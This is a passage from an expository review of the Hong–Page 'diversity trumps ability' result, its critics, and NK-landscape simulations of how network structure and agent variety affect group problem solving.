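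Romaniega also objects to the premise that copies add nothing. On this premise, a hundred copies of a brilliant mathematician would get no further than one, but real people could divide the work or take over when someone tired. Thompson similarly objects that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people probably wouldn't. Exact copies are common in software, though. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw partly on formal results about diversity to argue that breakthroughs will come from varied groups of AI agents.

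Hong and Page anticipated part of this criticism. They call the identical agents an artefact of the simplified version of the theorem, which has a finite number of solutions, and write that the best agents in the general version are similar but not necessarily the same. Romaniega replies that the general version must also assume that agents who score close to the best agent search in much the same way as it does. Both versions therefore assume that the top performers are similar, although Hong and Page present this as a finding.

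That premise matters a good deal. Suppose two equally good agents have different strengths. One always solves the problem from solution c but gets stuck at a and b, and the other moves from a and b to c but no further. If a, b and c are worth 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, both agents average 0.625. Together they always reach the optimum, so no random group can do better. Hong and Page rule out such cases by assuming a unique best agent, and exact ties are rare. But Romaniega notes that an employer can measure ability only roughly, so several applicants will often look equally good, and they may well have different strengths.

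In Romaniega's own small example, which has no copies, two weaker agents together beat a stronger one, although he claims that a group without Agent 1 cannot outperform it. Agents 2 and 3 together get from a and b to c, which gives them an average of 0.81, against 0.75 for Agent 1. They never reach d unless they start there, so in that sense they solve nothing that Agent 1 can't, but they do better on the average score that the theorem uses. Picking a pair at random is still slightly worse than picking by ability. The three possible pairs score 1.00, 0.81 and 0.75, an average of 0.85. Picking by ability means taking Agent 1 and either of the other two, who are tied, which gives 1.00 or 0.75, an average of 0.875.

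The size of the pool also matters. Page, whom Romaniega quotes, says that the best ten people from a pool of only 15 should beat a random ten, because the best ten are bound to be diverse. Page requires a large pool and teams of more than a handful. Most hiring committees have much smaller pools than the simulation's 1,320 agents.

The simulation avoids the worst of the problem because each of its 1,320 agents exists only once, but some agents are still near-copies of others. When Thompson repeated the simulation with jumps of up to 20, three of the ten best agents used the jumps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and two others used 4, 12 and 13. The order affects an agent's route but not the points at which it gets stuck. So when one of the three is stuck, the other two are too, and the ten best agents are in effect only seven.

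### Members who make things worse

In both the simulation and the theorem, an agent never replaces a solution with a worse one. As Mayo-Wilson observes, this means that an extra member can never make a group do worse. It also means that a group never ends in disagreement, since it stops only at a solution that no member would change.

Romaniega drops this assumption to prove a theorem he calls "ability trumps diversity". In his model, the discussion ends if one member changes the solution and the next member changes it straight back. The members of his able group never make a solution worse, and for some starting points they all know the best answer. His diverse group has many more ways to improve a solution, but one of its members makes one particular solution worse. The able group always reaches the optimum, while the diverse group sometimes stops before reaching it because one member reverses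 another's change.

The name of this theorem is as misleading as the slogan it reverses. For every wrong solution outside its common knowledge, the able group has exactly one member who can improve it, so the group has all the diversity that Hong and Page's theorem requires. The diverse group loses because of a single harmful move, and even the smallest shortfall counts as a loss. Romaniega shows that Hong and Page's result depends heavily on members never making harmful moves. He claims no social content for his theorem and offers it to show how far the choice of assumptions decides which group wins.

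That dependence matters for real groups, where a confident member can talk the others out of a correct answer. Romaniega uses it against Landemore, who has written that deliberation rarely ends in unanimity but defends the premises of a theorem in which it always does. Landemore argues more broadly that including more people is the easiest way to make a group more diverse, and so cleverer. Hong and Page's theorem can't support this without some guarantee that the extra people do no harm. The models also assume that all members agree on which solutions are better.

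### Diversity or randomness

Thompson also disputes the simulation. She notes that it isn't an instance of the theorem, because it breaks the diversity assumption. An agent with jumps of up to 20 can get from the second-highest point to the highest only if the highest is within 20 points ahead. On a ring of 2,000 points the chance of this is about 1%, so in nearly all cases no agent can leave the second-highest point. The simulation is therefore separate evidence, about one particular kind of problem.

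Thompson then questions whether diversity explains the simulation's outcome. If it does, a group with the greatest possible diversity should do even better than a random one. She built such groups of ten, using Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and every one scored below the median of 200 random groups. She concludes that the simulation illustrates the long-known fact in computer science that adding randomness often improves an algorithm. She also objects to calling a count of mismatched numbers "diversity", since one could just as well call it "hostility" and conclude that hostile groups do best.

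Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, replied that Thompson's finding shows a fault in Hong and Page's measure of diversity. The measure counts two heuristics as completely different if their numbers differ at every position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) have the maximum diversity although both agents get stuck at the same points. The ten agents (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) also differ from one another at every position, but together they use only ten of the 20 possible jump lengths, while a random group of ten uses 16 on average.

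Singer proposed instead measuring coverage, the share of all possible jump lengths that at least one member uses. According to Landemore and Sakai, coverage explains the success of random groups much better than the original measure, and groups with the greatest coverage outperform random groups.

The agents Thompson lists from her own run fit this explanation. Her ten best agents used ten different jump lengths, and her sample of ten random agents used 19. A group with c jump lengths can get stuck only at a point higher than the c points those jumps reach. The highest of c + 1 random values between 0 and 100 averages 100 × (c + 1)/(c + 2), which is 80 for a single agent's three jumps, 92 for ten jumps and 95 for 19. Actual scores are somewhat higher because more starting points lead to the higher peaks, but these estimates get the order and rough size of the differences right.

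Coverage is therefore a good reply to the charge of randomness, because a random draw helps only by bringing different jumps into the group. It is also a partial reply to the complaint about wording, since the mechanism is the same whatever it is called, and it is closer to what people usually mean by complementary skills than to hostility. But it makes the simulation look less surprising, because a random group with 19 of the 20 jump lengths checks nearly every point within reach.

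Coverage is also harder to get in real life. Mayo-Wilson points out that the simulation draws its agents from all the heuristics its rules allow, while real people share schooling, professional training and social backgrounds that make their methods similar. A random draw of 20 accountants may cover little more than the 20 best accountants do. To get the benefit, an organisation would have to find out how people work on problems, but the test in Hong and Page's hiring example measures only how well they do.

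### What the result can still support

Landemore and Sakai tried to establish how far the result holds outside the original model. They searched 2,662 publications that cite Hong and Page's work, added some studies by hand, and ended up with eleven that contain the original simulation, repeat it or analyse its mathematics. Eight of these are simulations, and in all eight, diverse groups outperformed the ablest agents when the landscape was as unpredictable as Hong and Page's.

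The result also held when all the agents searched at once from the same point and then continued together from the best solution, instead of taking turns. It held when agents made mistakes in passing on their solutions, and when subgroups sent representatives to a higher-level meeting. But the most able agents did better in one variant, in which a solution was a string of binary digits and agents always began at the same place.

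This is good evidence that the simulation result is not a fluke of Hong and Page's programming, but the eight studies are not all independent. Five use Singer's program or a version of it, and two of the others have the same two authors. Their agreement is also limited to landscapes with almost no regularity. Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the advantage of diverse groups shrinks or reverses on less random landscapes.

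Landemore and Sakai conclude that ordinary citizens should have the greatest say on the least predictable political questions, with more power for experts as questions become more predictable. They rank policy areas using an index of how often newspapers mention each area together with uncertainty. By this index, health care is the least predictable area, with a score of 132, and monetary policy the most predictable, with 96. They admit that the index is a crude stand-in. Newspapers may mention uncertainty about health care because politicians keep changing their plans, even if the effects of a health policy are easier to foresee than the height of the next point on Hong and Page's ring. A health economist may have good reasons to expect a policy similar to a successful one to work too, but no agent on the ring could have such reasons.

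## Smooth and random problems: two meanings of difficulty

On Hong and Page's ring, a good solution gives no hint of where a better one might be. A four-digit bicycle lock is difficult because it also has no pattern to exploit. If the code is 4271, then 4270 fails just as 9813 does, and a thief who tries 4270 doesn't learn that he was close.

Finding the best station on an old radio is difficult for another reason. The sound gets clearer as the dial nears a station, so the listener can tell which way to turn. But a listener who makes only small turns, and turns back whenever the sound gets worse, will stay with the first station they find even if there is a better one further along the dial. The sound quality follows a pattern, but its peaks are too far apart for this listener to get from one to the next.

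A single change can make a problem easier in one of these ways and harder in the other. Grim and colleagues made such a change to Hong and Page's simulation, and it was enough to make groups of the best agents outperform random groups.

### Smoothing the ring

Grim and colleagues give random values to only some of the ring's 2,000 points and connect them with straight lines. A "smoothing factor" sets the distance between these points. With a factor of 6, each gap is a random whole number from 1 to 12, so they are about 6 steps apart on average. A factor of 0 leaves the original ring.

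Suppose the factor is 3, the first point is worth 40, and the first gap is 4. If the point at the end of the gap is worth 80, the three points between are worth 50, 60 and 70. An agent that can jump one point ahead will climb from 40 to 80 in four moves, which would take luck on the original ring. If the next gap is 6 and ends at a point worth 20, the values slope down, and the agent can leave the 80 only with a jump long enough to clear the valley.

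Those valleys get wider as the ring gets smoother. A random point is a peak if it is higher than the random points on either side of it, which happens one time in three, so peaks are about three times the smoothing factor apart. With a factor of 6 this is roughly 18 points, while the longest jump in the simulation is 12. As a result, the average score of nine random agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from about 0.95 on the original ring to 0.756 at a factor of 6. For this reason, Grim and colleagues refuse to describe a smoother ring as simply an easier one. Hong and Page's definition of a difficult problem doesn't distinguish between these rings, because no agent always finds the highest point on any of them, so they all count as difficult.

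A landscape can be so smooth that it has only one peak. *When more of the same is better* (2016) found that a homogeneous group whose members all used the best strategy performed best on landscapes without local peaks, while diversity helped on landscapes with many local peaks. The smoothed rings fall between these cases because they have gentle slopes but many peaks.

### Where the lead changes sides

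Grim and colleagues first repeated the original simulation, with groups of nine. Across 1,000 random rings, the random agents averaged 94.8 and the best agents 92.5, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They then created 100 rings for each smoothing factor from 0 to 20. The random group's lead shrank as the rings got smoother and disappeared at a factor of 4. Above 4, the best agents were ahead, scoring 0.760 against 0.756 at a factor of 6.

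That lead is only 0.4 points out of 100, about a sixth of the random group's lead on the original ring. The exact crossover point is also uncertain. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the same paper by Grim, Singer and colleagues, also reports a set of runs in which the two groups changed places between factors 5 and 6.

The table shows how the best agents change as the ring gets smoother. The second column gives the correlation between the agents' scores on one ring and their scores on another with the same smoothing factor. The third and fourth columns give the share of the nine best agents whose three jumps included a 1 and a 12, respectively.

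| Smoothing factor | Correlation between rings | Best agents with jump 1 | Best agents with jump 12 | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 22% | 27% | Random |
| 1 | 0.89 | 100% | 33% | Random |
| 2 | 0.96 | 100% | 62% | Random |
| 4 | 0.98 | 100% | 96% | Crossover |
| 6 | 0.98 | 99% | 100% | Best |
| 20 | 0.95 | 88% | 100% | Best |

An agent with a jump of 1 can follow any slope up to its top, while a jump of 12 gives the best chance of crossing a valley. On a fairly rough ring, a jump of 2 can make an agent miss a peak. An agent one step below a peak worth 80 may leap over it to a point worth 75, and it can't step back because agents move round the ring in one direction only. At a factor of 2, no agent in the top nine had a jump of 2 or 3. Grim and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain which middle-sized jumps did well.

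On smooth rings, the best agents are still much alike, but they all have the two most important jumps. A random group has more kinds of jumps, though some are useless or harmful.

### Why ability needs a pattern

If an agent on the original ring is at a point worth 60, any point it hasn't yet checked has a 40% chance of being higher, whether it is one step ahead or twelve. So there is no reason to prefer one jump to another before the values are known. Some agents score higher than others on a particular ring, but mostly because its random values happen to suit their jumps. On the first of ten random rings that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best agents had jumps of both 4 and 12. On the next two rings, none of the best agents had either jump. Grim and colleagues suggest calling such agents the luckiest rather than the most able.

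They tested this by scoring all 1,320 agents on pairs of rings. On random rings the correlation was 0.16, so an agent's score on one ring accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores on the other. The correlation may not be zero because some combinations of jumps waste effort. For example, an agent with the jumps 3, 2 and 1, in that order, sometimes checks a point it has already rejected. At a smoothing factor of 2 the correlation was 0.96, so the score on one ring accounted for about 93% of the variation on the other. Comparing the two halves of a single ring gave almost the same results.

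Grim and colleagues think that real expertise has to carry over in this way. Someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be able to judge last year's. They conclude that diversity beats ability only where it is unclear whether the ability is genuine expertise. Their figures don't quite support this, because random groups still win at factors of 1 and 2, where the correlation is already 0.89 and 0.96. On such problems ability is real and carries over, but variety helps more. In the earlier version of the paper, they write more cautiously that the two changes happen at roughly, though not exactly, the same point.

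Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, argue that a heuristic is useful only if the task has some structure or redundancy for it to exploit. They therefore doubt that a random ring, where almost nothing deserves to be called ability, can show how ability trades off against diversity.

An organisation like the one in Hong and Page's hiring example needs to know whether its problems have enough structure for ability to carry over from one to another. Some fields may have little such structure. Grim and colleagues cite research by James Shanteau and others that found remarkably little agreement among supposedly expert stockbrokers, polygraphers and livestock judges. An organisation can check by giving applicants a second problem of the same kind. If the top scorers on the first problem do no better than the others on the second, their first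 scores were mostly luck, and hiring them would bring in similar methods without much skill. If the ranking stays the same, the scores reflect ability, but the simulation shows that the top scorers still may not make the best group.

The two meanings of difficulty also matter for claims that diversity helps on hard problems. Reijula (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found in another landscape model that cognitive diversity and learning from others benefit a scientific community only if its problems are difficult enough. Grim and colleagues' results agree with this if "difficult" means having no pattern. But they conflict with it if "difficult" means that the peaks are too far apart for the available jumps, because the best agents do better than diverse ones on such problems.

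### What brings the random group back

The crossover at a factor of 4 holds for jumps of up to 12, groups of nine, and agents who take turns. Grim and colleagues changed each of these conditions.

Allowing longer jumps helped the random group. On rings with a smoothing factor of 8, the best agents did better when jumps were limited to 12 points, but the random agents did better when the limit was 24. Across many such combinations, Grim and colleagues found a "very rough 'rule of three'" in which random groups do better once the longest jump is about three times the smoothing factor.

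They explain this by coverage. In a larger pool, the few jumps that the best agents share make up a smaller share of the possible jumps, while random agents duplicate one another less. But allowing jumps of up to 24 also lets agents move further. A ring with a factor of 8 and jumps of up to 24 is roughly a ring with a factor of 4 and jumps of up to 12, stretched to twice its length, so it is not surprising that the lead switches between the best and random groups on both. Three times the smoothing factor is also the average distance between peaks. The rule may therefore mean that variety helps when some member can reach the next peak, and helps little when hardly anyone can. Drawing agents from a pool with more jump lengths but the same maximum would help to separate the two explanations, but there are only twelve whole numbers from 1 to 12.

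Whether members search in turn or all at once also matters. Hong and Page's agents take turns, which Grim and colleagues call a relay. In a tournament, the members all search at once and then continue together from the best point found. Hong and Page had reported no apparent difference between the two, but Grim and colleagues found a large one on smoother rings. When jumps could be longer than 10, the tournament gave random groups a strong advantage and removed much of the lead that the best agents had in a relay.

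This is probably because similar agents who start from the same point tend to climb to the same peak, so the group has only one result. Nine different agents may reach several peaks, and the group can take the highest. In a relay, the group doesn't compare peaks, because each agent starts from the peak the previous one reached. A meeting in which everyone develops a proposal separately before the group picks one is more like the tournament, while a draft passed from desk to desk is more like the relay.

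Grim and colleagues also compared groups of three, six and nine, and found that smaller groups gained more from having the best agents. A few random agents leave many jumps uncovered. In larger groups, random agents add most of the missing jumps, while extra top scorers mostly repeat jumps the group already has.

Mixed groups often did better than groups of only top scorers or only random agents. Grim and colleagues tested groups of nine with every combination of the two. In a relay on rings with a smoothing factor above 8, replacing random agents with top scorers improved the group until it had seven or eight top scorers, but a group of nine top scorers did worse. In a tournament, every mixed group beat both pure groups at every smoothing factor, and the best mixture had only three or four top scorers. A few top scorers seem to be enough to supply the most useful jumps, and the remaining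 places are better filled by other agents.

These comparisons show only how the groups ranked, not by how much a mixed group won, because Grim and colleagues rescaled the scores at each smoothing factor so that the best group had 1 and the worst 0. They also found that the single best agent usually did far worse than any of the groups, except in relays on very smooth rings (factors between 20 and 30, jumps of up to 24), where it outperformed nine random agents.

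### How narrow the limits are

Lukas Wallrich, who also led the large meta-analysis of team diversity, rebuilt both simulations from scratch in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers* (2022). He reproduced the main findings of Hong and Page and of Grim and colleagues. After looking more closely at the data, he judged the limits that Grim and colleagues had stressed to be less severe than they had suggested, and he concluded that diversity on the whole still appears to beat ability in simulations of this type.

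Grim and colleagues' figures give this some support. Their main finding, that random groups win only in a narrow range of smoothing factors, counts every factor equally. But random groups lead by 2.3 points out of 100 on the original ring and trail by only 0.4 at a factor of 6. Someone who had to choose a group without knowing how smooth the problem was would lose little by choosing the random one if the problem was smooth, and could gain more if it was not. Longer jumps or a tournament make the case for random groups stronger. But if most real problems are smooth, the best group is usually the right choice, though its advantage is so small that the effort of finding the best people could outweigh it.

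In both simulations, a random group can also cover all or nearly all of the possible jumps, which may not be true of real problems. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving*, argue that Hong and Page's task is too impoverished for ability to play a meaningful role. When they repeated the original simulation, the ten random agents together had all twelve possible jumps in nearly half of the runs, and lacked two or more in only 13%. Their 2022 paper gives this last figure for "more than two", which is probably a slip. Ten agents with three random jumps each should have all twelve 46% of the time, lack two or more 13% of the time, and lack more than two only about 1% of the time.

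So the random group usually has nearly all twelve jumps, which works better than even a well-chosen set of a few. Most real teams lack many of the methods that could apply to their problem. A random group of three would lack five of the twelve jumps on average.

### A stairway for experts

To make ability matter, Reijula and Kuorikoski added a "stairway" to the random ring, a series of points with steadily rising values. Only certain jumps lead from one stair to the next. If the gaps between stairs alternate between 5 and 12 points, an agent with both jumps can climb all the way, while an agent with a jump of 5 but not 12 gets stuck after a stair or two unless a random point happens to help it. They measure the task's complexity by the number of different jumps the stairway requires.

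On stairways that needed three different jumps, groups of the best agents generally beat random groups, but their lead shrank as the groups grew, and above ten members the difference was not significant. Much of this pattern is explained by how likely a random group is to have all three jumps. Only six of the 1,320 agents have all three, one for each possible order, and these six are likely to be among the top scorers. A random group may have to combine jumps from several members. Three random agents have all three jumps between them only 17% of the time, compared with 84% for ten agents and 99% for 20.

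Reijula and Kuorikoski then varied group size and complexity together. Groups chosen for ability did clearly better when they were small and the stairway needed few different jumps. Random groups had a slight advantage when they were large and the stairway needed many. If a stairway needs four or more jumps, no agent with three can climb it alone, so individual tests can't identify anyone who has the whole solution. A group of similar top scorers may also all be missing the same jump.

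This trade-off is more convincing than the one on the random ring, because here the best agents are suited to the task. It also agrees with Grim and colleagues on group size, although the two landscapes have little in common. But what counts as a large group depends on there being only twelve jumps to collect. If there were a hundred methods, ten random people would rarely have the right three.

### When extra methods open no new ground

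Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested the model that Hong and Page used in 2001. Each solution is a string of binary digits with a randomly assigned value, and each of an agent's heuristics flips a fixed set of digits. For example, a heuristic that flips only the last digit turns 101 into 100. Hong and Page used this model to explain why diversity helps, but later ran their famous simulation on the ring.

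Reijula and Kuorikoski found no systematic difference between random groups and groups of the best agents when each search began from a random string and the order of the heuristics varied. The best agents clearly did better when the groups began from the same string on which the agents had been tested alone, and used their heuristics in the same order. Like the top scorers on a random ring, the best agents had been selected for one particular route, so they lost their advantage when they started somewhere else.

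The absence of any advantage for diversity is harder to explain, since a random landscape should favour it. Reijula and Kuorikoski trace it to how flips combine. Flipping the same digits twice restores the original string, so an agent who uses heuristic A, then B, then A again ends up where B alone would have led. An agent with four heuristics can therefore reach at most 16 of the 4,096 twelve-digit strings from any starting point, however long it searches. On the ring, by contrast, repeating a jump leads to a new point until the agent has gone all the way round.

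In this model, an extra heuristic gives an agent more options but doesn't let it reach distant strings. It doubles the number of strings within reach from 16 to 32, but the average value of the best one rises only from 94 to 97. This limit arises because each agent has only a few fixed sets of digits it can flip. It doesn't apply to models in which agents can change any single digit at a time and the value of one digit depends on the others.

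## Interdependent choices: NK landscapes

For the home baker, less yeast and a longer rise each spoiled the loaf on its own, but together they made the best one. Larger problems can have many such links between their parts. Gomez and Lazer mention school districts, where some changes to the curriculum work only if the school also changes its timetable. The points on Hong and Page's ring have no parts, so the ring can't represent links like these, but the NK model can. Biologists developed the model to describe how genes influence one another's effects, and social scientists later adopted it as a model of problem solving (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*).

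### How the model works

N is the number of yes-or-no choices that make up a solution. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, three choices give eight possible solutions, from 000 to 111. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1, which depends on that choice and on K of the others. The value of a solution is the average of its N contributions:

V = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

A computer picks all the possible contributions at random. If K is 2, each choice's contribution depends on three digits, which have eight possible combinations, so the computer picks eight numbers for each choice.

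When K is 0, the better answer to each choice doesn't depend on the others. Suppose three choices contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 if the answer is no, and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 if it is yes. The solution 000, which answers no to all three, is worth the average of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.40. Changing the first digit to 1 raises the value to 0.50, then changing the second raises it to 0.70, and changing the third raises it to 0.80. Each change is an improvement whatever the order, so the landscape has a single peak that any solver can reach one step at a time.

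When K is at its maximum, N − 1, each contribution depends on every digit, so changing any digit replaces all N contributions with new random numbers. Neighbouring solutions therefore have unrelated values, as on Hong and Page's ring. A solution is a peak if it is better than all N solutions that differ from it by one digit. The probability of this is 1/(N + 1), so landscapes have two peaks on average with three choices and 2,048 with 15.

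The table shows a landscape with N = 3 and K = 2 and lists where two solvers stop from each starting point. One solver changes one digit at a time, and the other always changes exactly two. Each takes the best improvement available.

| Start | Value | Solver stops at | Partner stops at | Together they stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.40 | 100 (0.50) | 011 (0.60) | 111 (0.90) |
| 001 | 0.30 | 111 (0.90) | 111 (0.90) | 111 (0.90) |
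| 010 | 0.35 | 111 (0.90) | 111 (0.90) | 111 (0.90) |
| 100 | 0.50 | 100 (0.50) | 111 (0.90) | 111 (0.90) |
| 011 | 0.60 | 111 (0.90) | 011 (0.60) | 111 (0.90) |
| 101 | 0.45 | 111 (0.90) | 011 (0.60) | 111 (0.90) |
| 110 | 0.42 | 111 (0.90) | 011 (0.60) | 111 (0.90) |
| 111 | 0.90 | 111 (0.90) | 111 (0.90) | 111 (0.90) |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

From 000, the solver can get to 001 (0.30), 010 (0.35) or 100 (0.50), so she moves to 100. Its other neighbours, 110 and 101, are worth 0.42 and 0.45, so she is stuck. Her partner can then change the last two digits together to reach 111. He couldn't have got there from 000 on his own, because changing two digits at a time never turns an even number of 1s into an odd number. He would have stopped at 011, from which she could reach 111 with one change.

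The partner is less able than the solver (0.75 against 0.80), but he adds 0.10, whereas a second solver with her method would add nothing. When K = 0, he would add nothing either, because the solver always reaches the top alone.

Most studies use values of K between these extremes. Changing one digit replaces the contribution of that choice and of every choice that depends on it, or K + 1 contributions on average. With N = 15 and K = 7, a single change replaces about eight of the 15 contributions and leaves the other seven unchanged. A good solution's neighbours are therefore better than average, but there are still many peaks. Raising K makes a problem more rugged without changing its size.

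Before they report results, researchers usually divide each solution's value by the highest value on the landscape and raise the result to the 8th or 10th power, because otherwise most solutions would look about equally good. After the 8th power, a solution worth 90% of the best one scores only 0.43. Large gaps between groups' scores can therefore come from small gaps in the original values.

### Copying from neighbours

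Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, used NK landscapes to study what happens when many solvers work on the same problem and can see some of the others' solutions. In models of this type, agents start with random solutions. Like Gomez and Lazer's agents, each one copies its neighbours' best solution if that beats its own, and otherwise tries a small change, usually to one digit. All the agents search the same way, so the population has only transient diversity.

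According to Smaldino and colleagues' summary of the result, dense networks, in which agents have many links, were best for simple problems, and sparse networks were best for complex ones. Gomez and Lazer add that efficient communication made solutions improve faster at first but left them worse in the long run. Suppose 100 agents work on a problem with 20 choices. If everyone can see everyone else, they all copy the best starting solution in the first round. They can then test only the 20 solutions that differ from it by one digit, so most of them repeat each other's attempts. If they instead form a ring in which each agent sees two others on either side, the best solution takes 25 rounds to reach the far side. During that time, distant agents can climb other peaks, one of which may be higher. If the problem has only one peak, the delay just slows the group down.

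A population can also keep its variety if its members copy one another imperfectly or reluctantly. Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, simulated agents that sometimes miscopied digits and agents that refused to copy a solution unless it was much better than their own. Both changes improved teams' solutions to complex problems but slowed the teams down. These agents didn't differ in how they searched, so a homogeneous team that is slow to agree can get some of the benefit that people usually expect from a diverse one.

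However, Smaldino and colleagues cite several studies in which dense networks did better than sparse ones on complex problems because something else was already preserving variety. In a model by Barkoczi and Galesic, for example, agents looked at a few neighbours and copied a solution only if most of them shared it. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) distinguishes copying from collaboration, in which agents use their different perspectives to find solutions they couldn't have reached otherwise. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense ones did better when they mostly collaborated. Agents in dense networks could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. Experiments with people have given less clear results, partly because people don't copy as readily as simulated agents.

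### Where to put people who search differently

Like the solver and her partner, agents can also differ in the changes they can make. Gomez and Lazer compared networks with the same agents in different places. Each network was a ring of 100 agents, half type A and half type B, with four neighbours apiece, working on a landscape with N = 20 and K = 5. One type might set the 3rd, 5th, 10th and 18th digits to 1, then try the same pattern moved along by one place, and so on until it had 20 candidates, and keep the best. The other type changed a different set of digits in a different way.

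Gomez and Lazer arranged the types in two blocks of 50, then in smaller and smaller blocks, and finally alternated them. The average final score over 10,000 landscapes rose at each step, from 0.47 with two blocks to 0.95 with full alternation. These scores exaggerate the difference because Gomez and Lazer raised the values to the 10th power. Without that step, the scores are about 93% and 99.5% of the best possible value.

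These networks differed only in who was next to whom. When an A agent gets stuck, a B neighbour may be able to improve its solution, as the partner did with 100. In a block of A agents, the neighbours are stuck at the same point. By the time a B agent sees the solution, a slightly higher-scoring one that neither type can improve may have replaced it. An organisation with two departments that use different methods but rarely talk is in much the same position, because most of its people work as if everyone used the same methods.

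For agents that differed only in their starting solutions, by contrast, clustering was best in the long run but lowered scores early on. Gomez and Lazer gave each of five starting solutions to 20 agents. If the agents are placed at random, about two thirds of them can have the best of the five solutions after one round, because they either start with it or have a neighbor who does. If agents with the same solution sit together in one block, only 24 can have it, the 20 who start with it and two more at each end of the block. The rest keep working on solutions that look worse but may lead to better ones.

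Gomez and Lazer conclude that universities and companies should bring different disciplines together, but that they may also need "hot houses" where like-minded people develop an idea in temporary shelter. These recommendations are hard to combine when people who share a method also share their ideas, as graduates of the same engineering school might. The simulations don't show what to do in that case, because agents with different methods started from unrelated solutions, and agents with clustered solutions all used the same method.

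The finding about different methods also held with five types of agent. Both findings held with other networks and on a different puzzle, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Gomez and Lazer say the findings don't apply to teams with specialised roles, such as baseball teams, because every agent in their model works on the whole problem.

### Hard workers and risk-takers

The solver's partner, who changes two digits at once, takes bigger risks than she does. *Hard Work, Risk-Taking, and Diversity in a Model of Collective Problem Solving* (Boroomand and Smaldino, 2021) compares the effects of such risk-taking with those of working harder. Normal agents in the model test one random single-digit change per round. Hard-working agents test several single-digit changes and keep the best. Risk-taking agents change a random number of digits, up to a fixed limit.

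On complex problems, hard work and risk-taking raised a team's final score, and moderate risk-taking raised it substantially. But risk-taking made teams slower to reach that score. On simple problems, risk-taking hurt performance, while hard work saved time.

The chances per attempt help explain this. Take a problem with 20 choices and a risk-taker who picks one or two digits at random each time. If the only way off a peak is to change two particular digits together, the risk-taker finds it about once in 400 attempts, while normal and hard-working agents never do. On a simple problem with 19 choices already right, a normal agent has a 1 in 20 chance per round of correcting the last one, and a hard worker who tests five different digits has a 1 in 4 chance. The risk-taker has only a 1 in 40 chance, because half of its attempts change two digits. Hard work can't free an agent from a peak, so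 it probably helps on complex problems by making agents choose steeper routes, which may lead to higher peaks.

Boroomand and Smaldino also found that larger teams generally solved problems better, partly because they were more diverse, and that more diverse teams reached higher scores in less time. According to Smaldino and colleagues, the diversity here was in the solutions members started with. A team with more starting points is more likely to have one near a high peak, which would help explain why diverse teams finished sooner.

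None of this establishes that a team needs members with different strategies. If moderate risk-taking helps, a uniform team of moderate risk-takers may do as well as a mixture of cautious and reckless members. *Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity* raises this objection to similar work on mixtures of learning strategies, arguing that the gains credited to diversity could have come from agents not following the others too closely (moderate non-conformity). When its simulation separated the two explanations, diverse learning strategies alone didn't produce the expected benefit. A fair test of diversity has to compare a mixed team with the best uniform team, not only with a uniform team of normal agents.

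### When members value the same solution differently

In all these models, everyone agrees on how good each solution is. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2024), in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, drop this assumption. They argue that how much a person benefits from a solution depends on that person's skills. In a multidisciplinary team, someone with strong analytical skills may benefit most from a mathematical solution, and a linguist from one that concerns language.

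Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents in random networks, with 15 choices per solution. In a homogeneous population, all agents share one NK landscape. In a diverse one, agents are divided into classes of equal size, and each class has its own separately generated landscape. A solution worth 0.9 to one class may be worth 0.1 to another, and each class has its own best solution. More classes mean more diversity. Agents copy and explore in the usual way. Performance is the average payoff, where each agent's payoff is the value of its solution to that agent. They ran each set-up 2,500 times.

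On the simple task (K = 0), all populations eventually reached the maximum score, but homogeneous ones reached it soonest. Each added class slowed the average agent until the delay levelled off, and some agents in diverse populations took far longer than the rest. More links reduced the delay but didn't remove it.

The difference comes from copying. An agent starts with a random solution, so about half of its 15 choices are wrong. On its own, testing one random digit per round, it would need about 40 rounds to correct them all. Among 1,000 agents who share a landscape, at least one will usually start with 13 or more choices right, and the others can soon copy it. With 20 classes, each class has only 50 members, and the best of them will usually start with 11 or 12 right. Most of an agent's neighbours also belong to other classes, and their solutions are good for them but not for the agent.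 Baumann and colleagues describe this as noise that stops the population from picking out good solutions and spreading them.

The complex task had K = 7, and no population reached the maximum on average. Here the effect of diversity depended on the number of links:

| Average links per agent | Homogeneous population | 20 skill classes |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | Faster, higher final score | Slower, lower final score |
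| About 40 | Faster, lower final score | Slower, higher final score |

As the number of links grew, homogeneous populations did worse and the best number of classes increased. In a fully connected population, where everyone sees everyone else, the homogeneous agents scored lowest of all.

Diversity harms performance on complex tasks through the same noise as on simple ones, but it can also help agents escape peaks, because a solution that is a peak for one agent may not be a peak for an agent with different skills. In the small landscape above, an agent can be stuck at 100 because 101 is worth less to it, even though 111 is worth 0.90. If a neighbour from another class copies 100, it can climb through 101 to 111, because it values these solutions at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The stuck agent can then copy 111 from the neighbour. On a completely random landscape with 15 choices, one solution in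 16 is a peak for any given agent, but only one in 256 is a peak for two agents from different classes.

The computer generates each class's landscape separately, though, so a solution that suits the neighbour will suit the stuck agent only by chance. The stuck agent still benefits because it sees solutions it couldn't have reached in single steps and can ignore the bad ones. This is probably why the number of links matters so much, since an agent that sees 40 such solutions is more likely to find a useful one than an agent that sees four.

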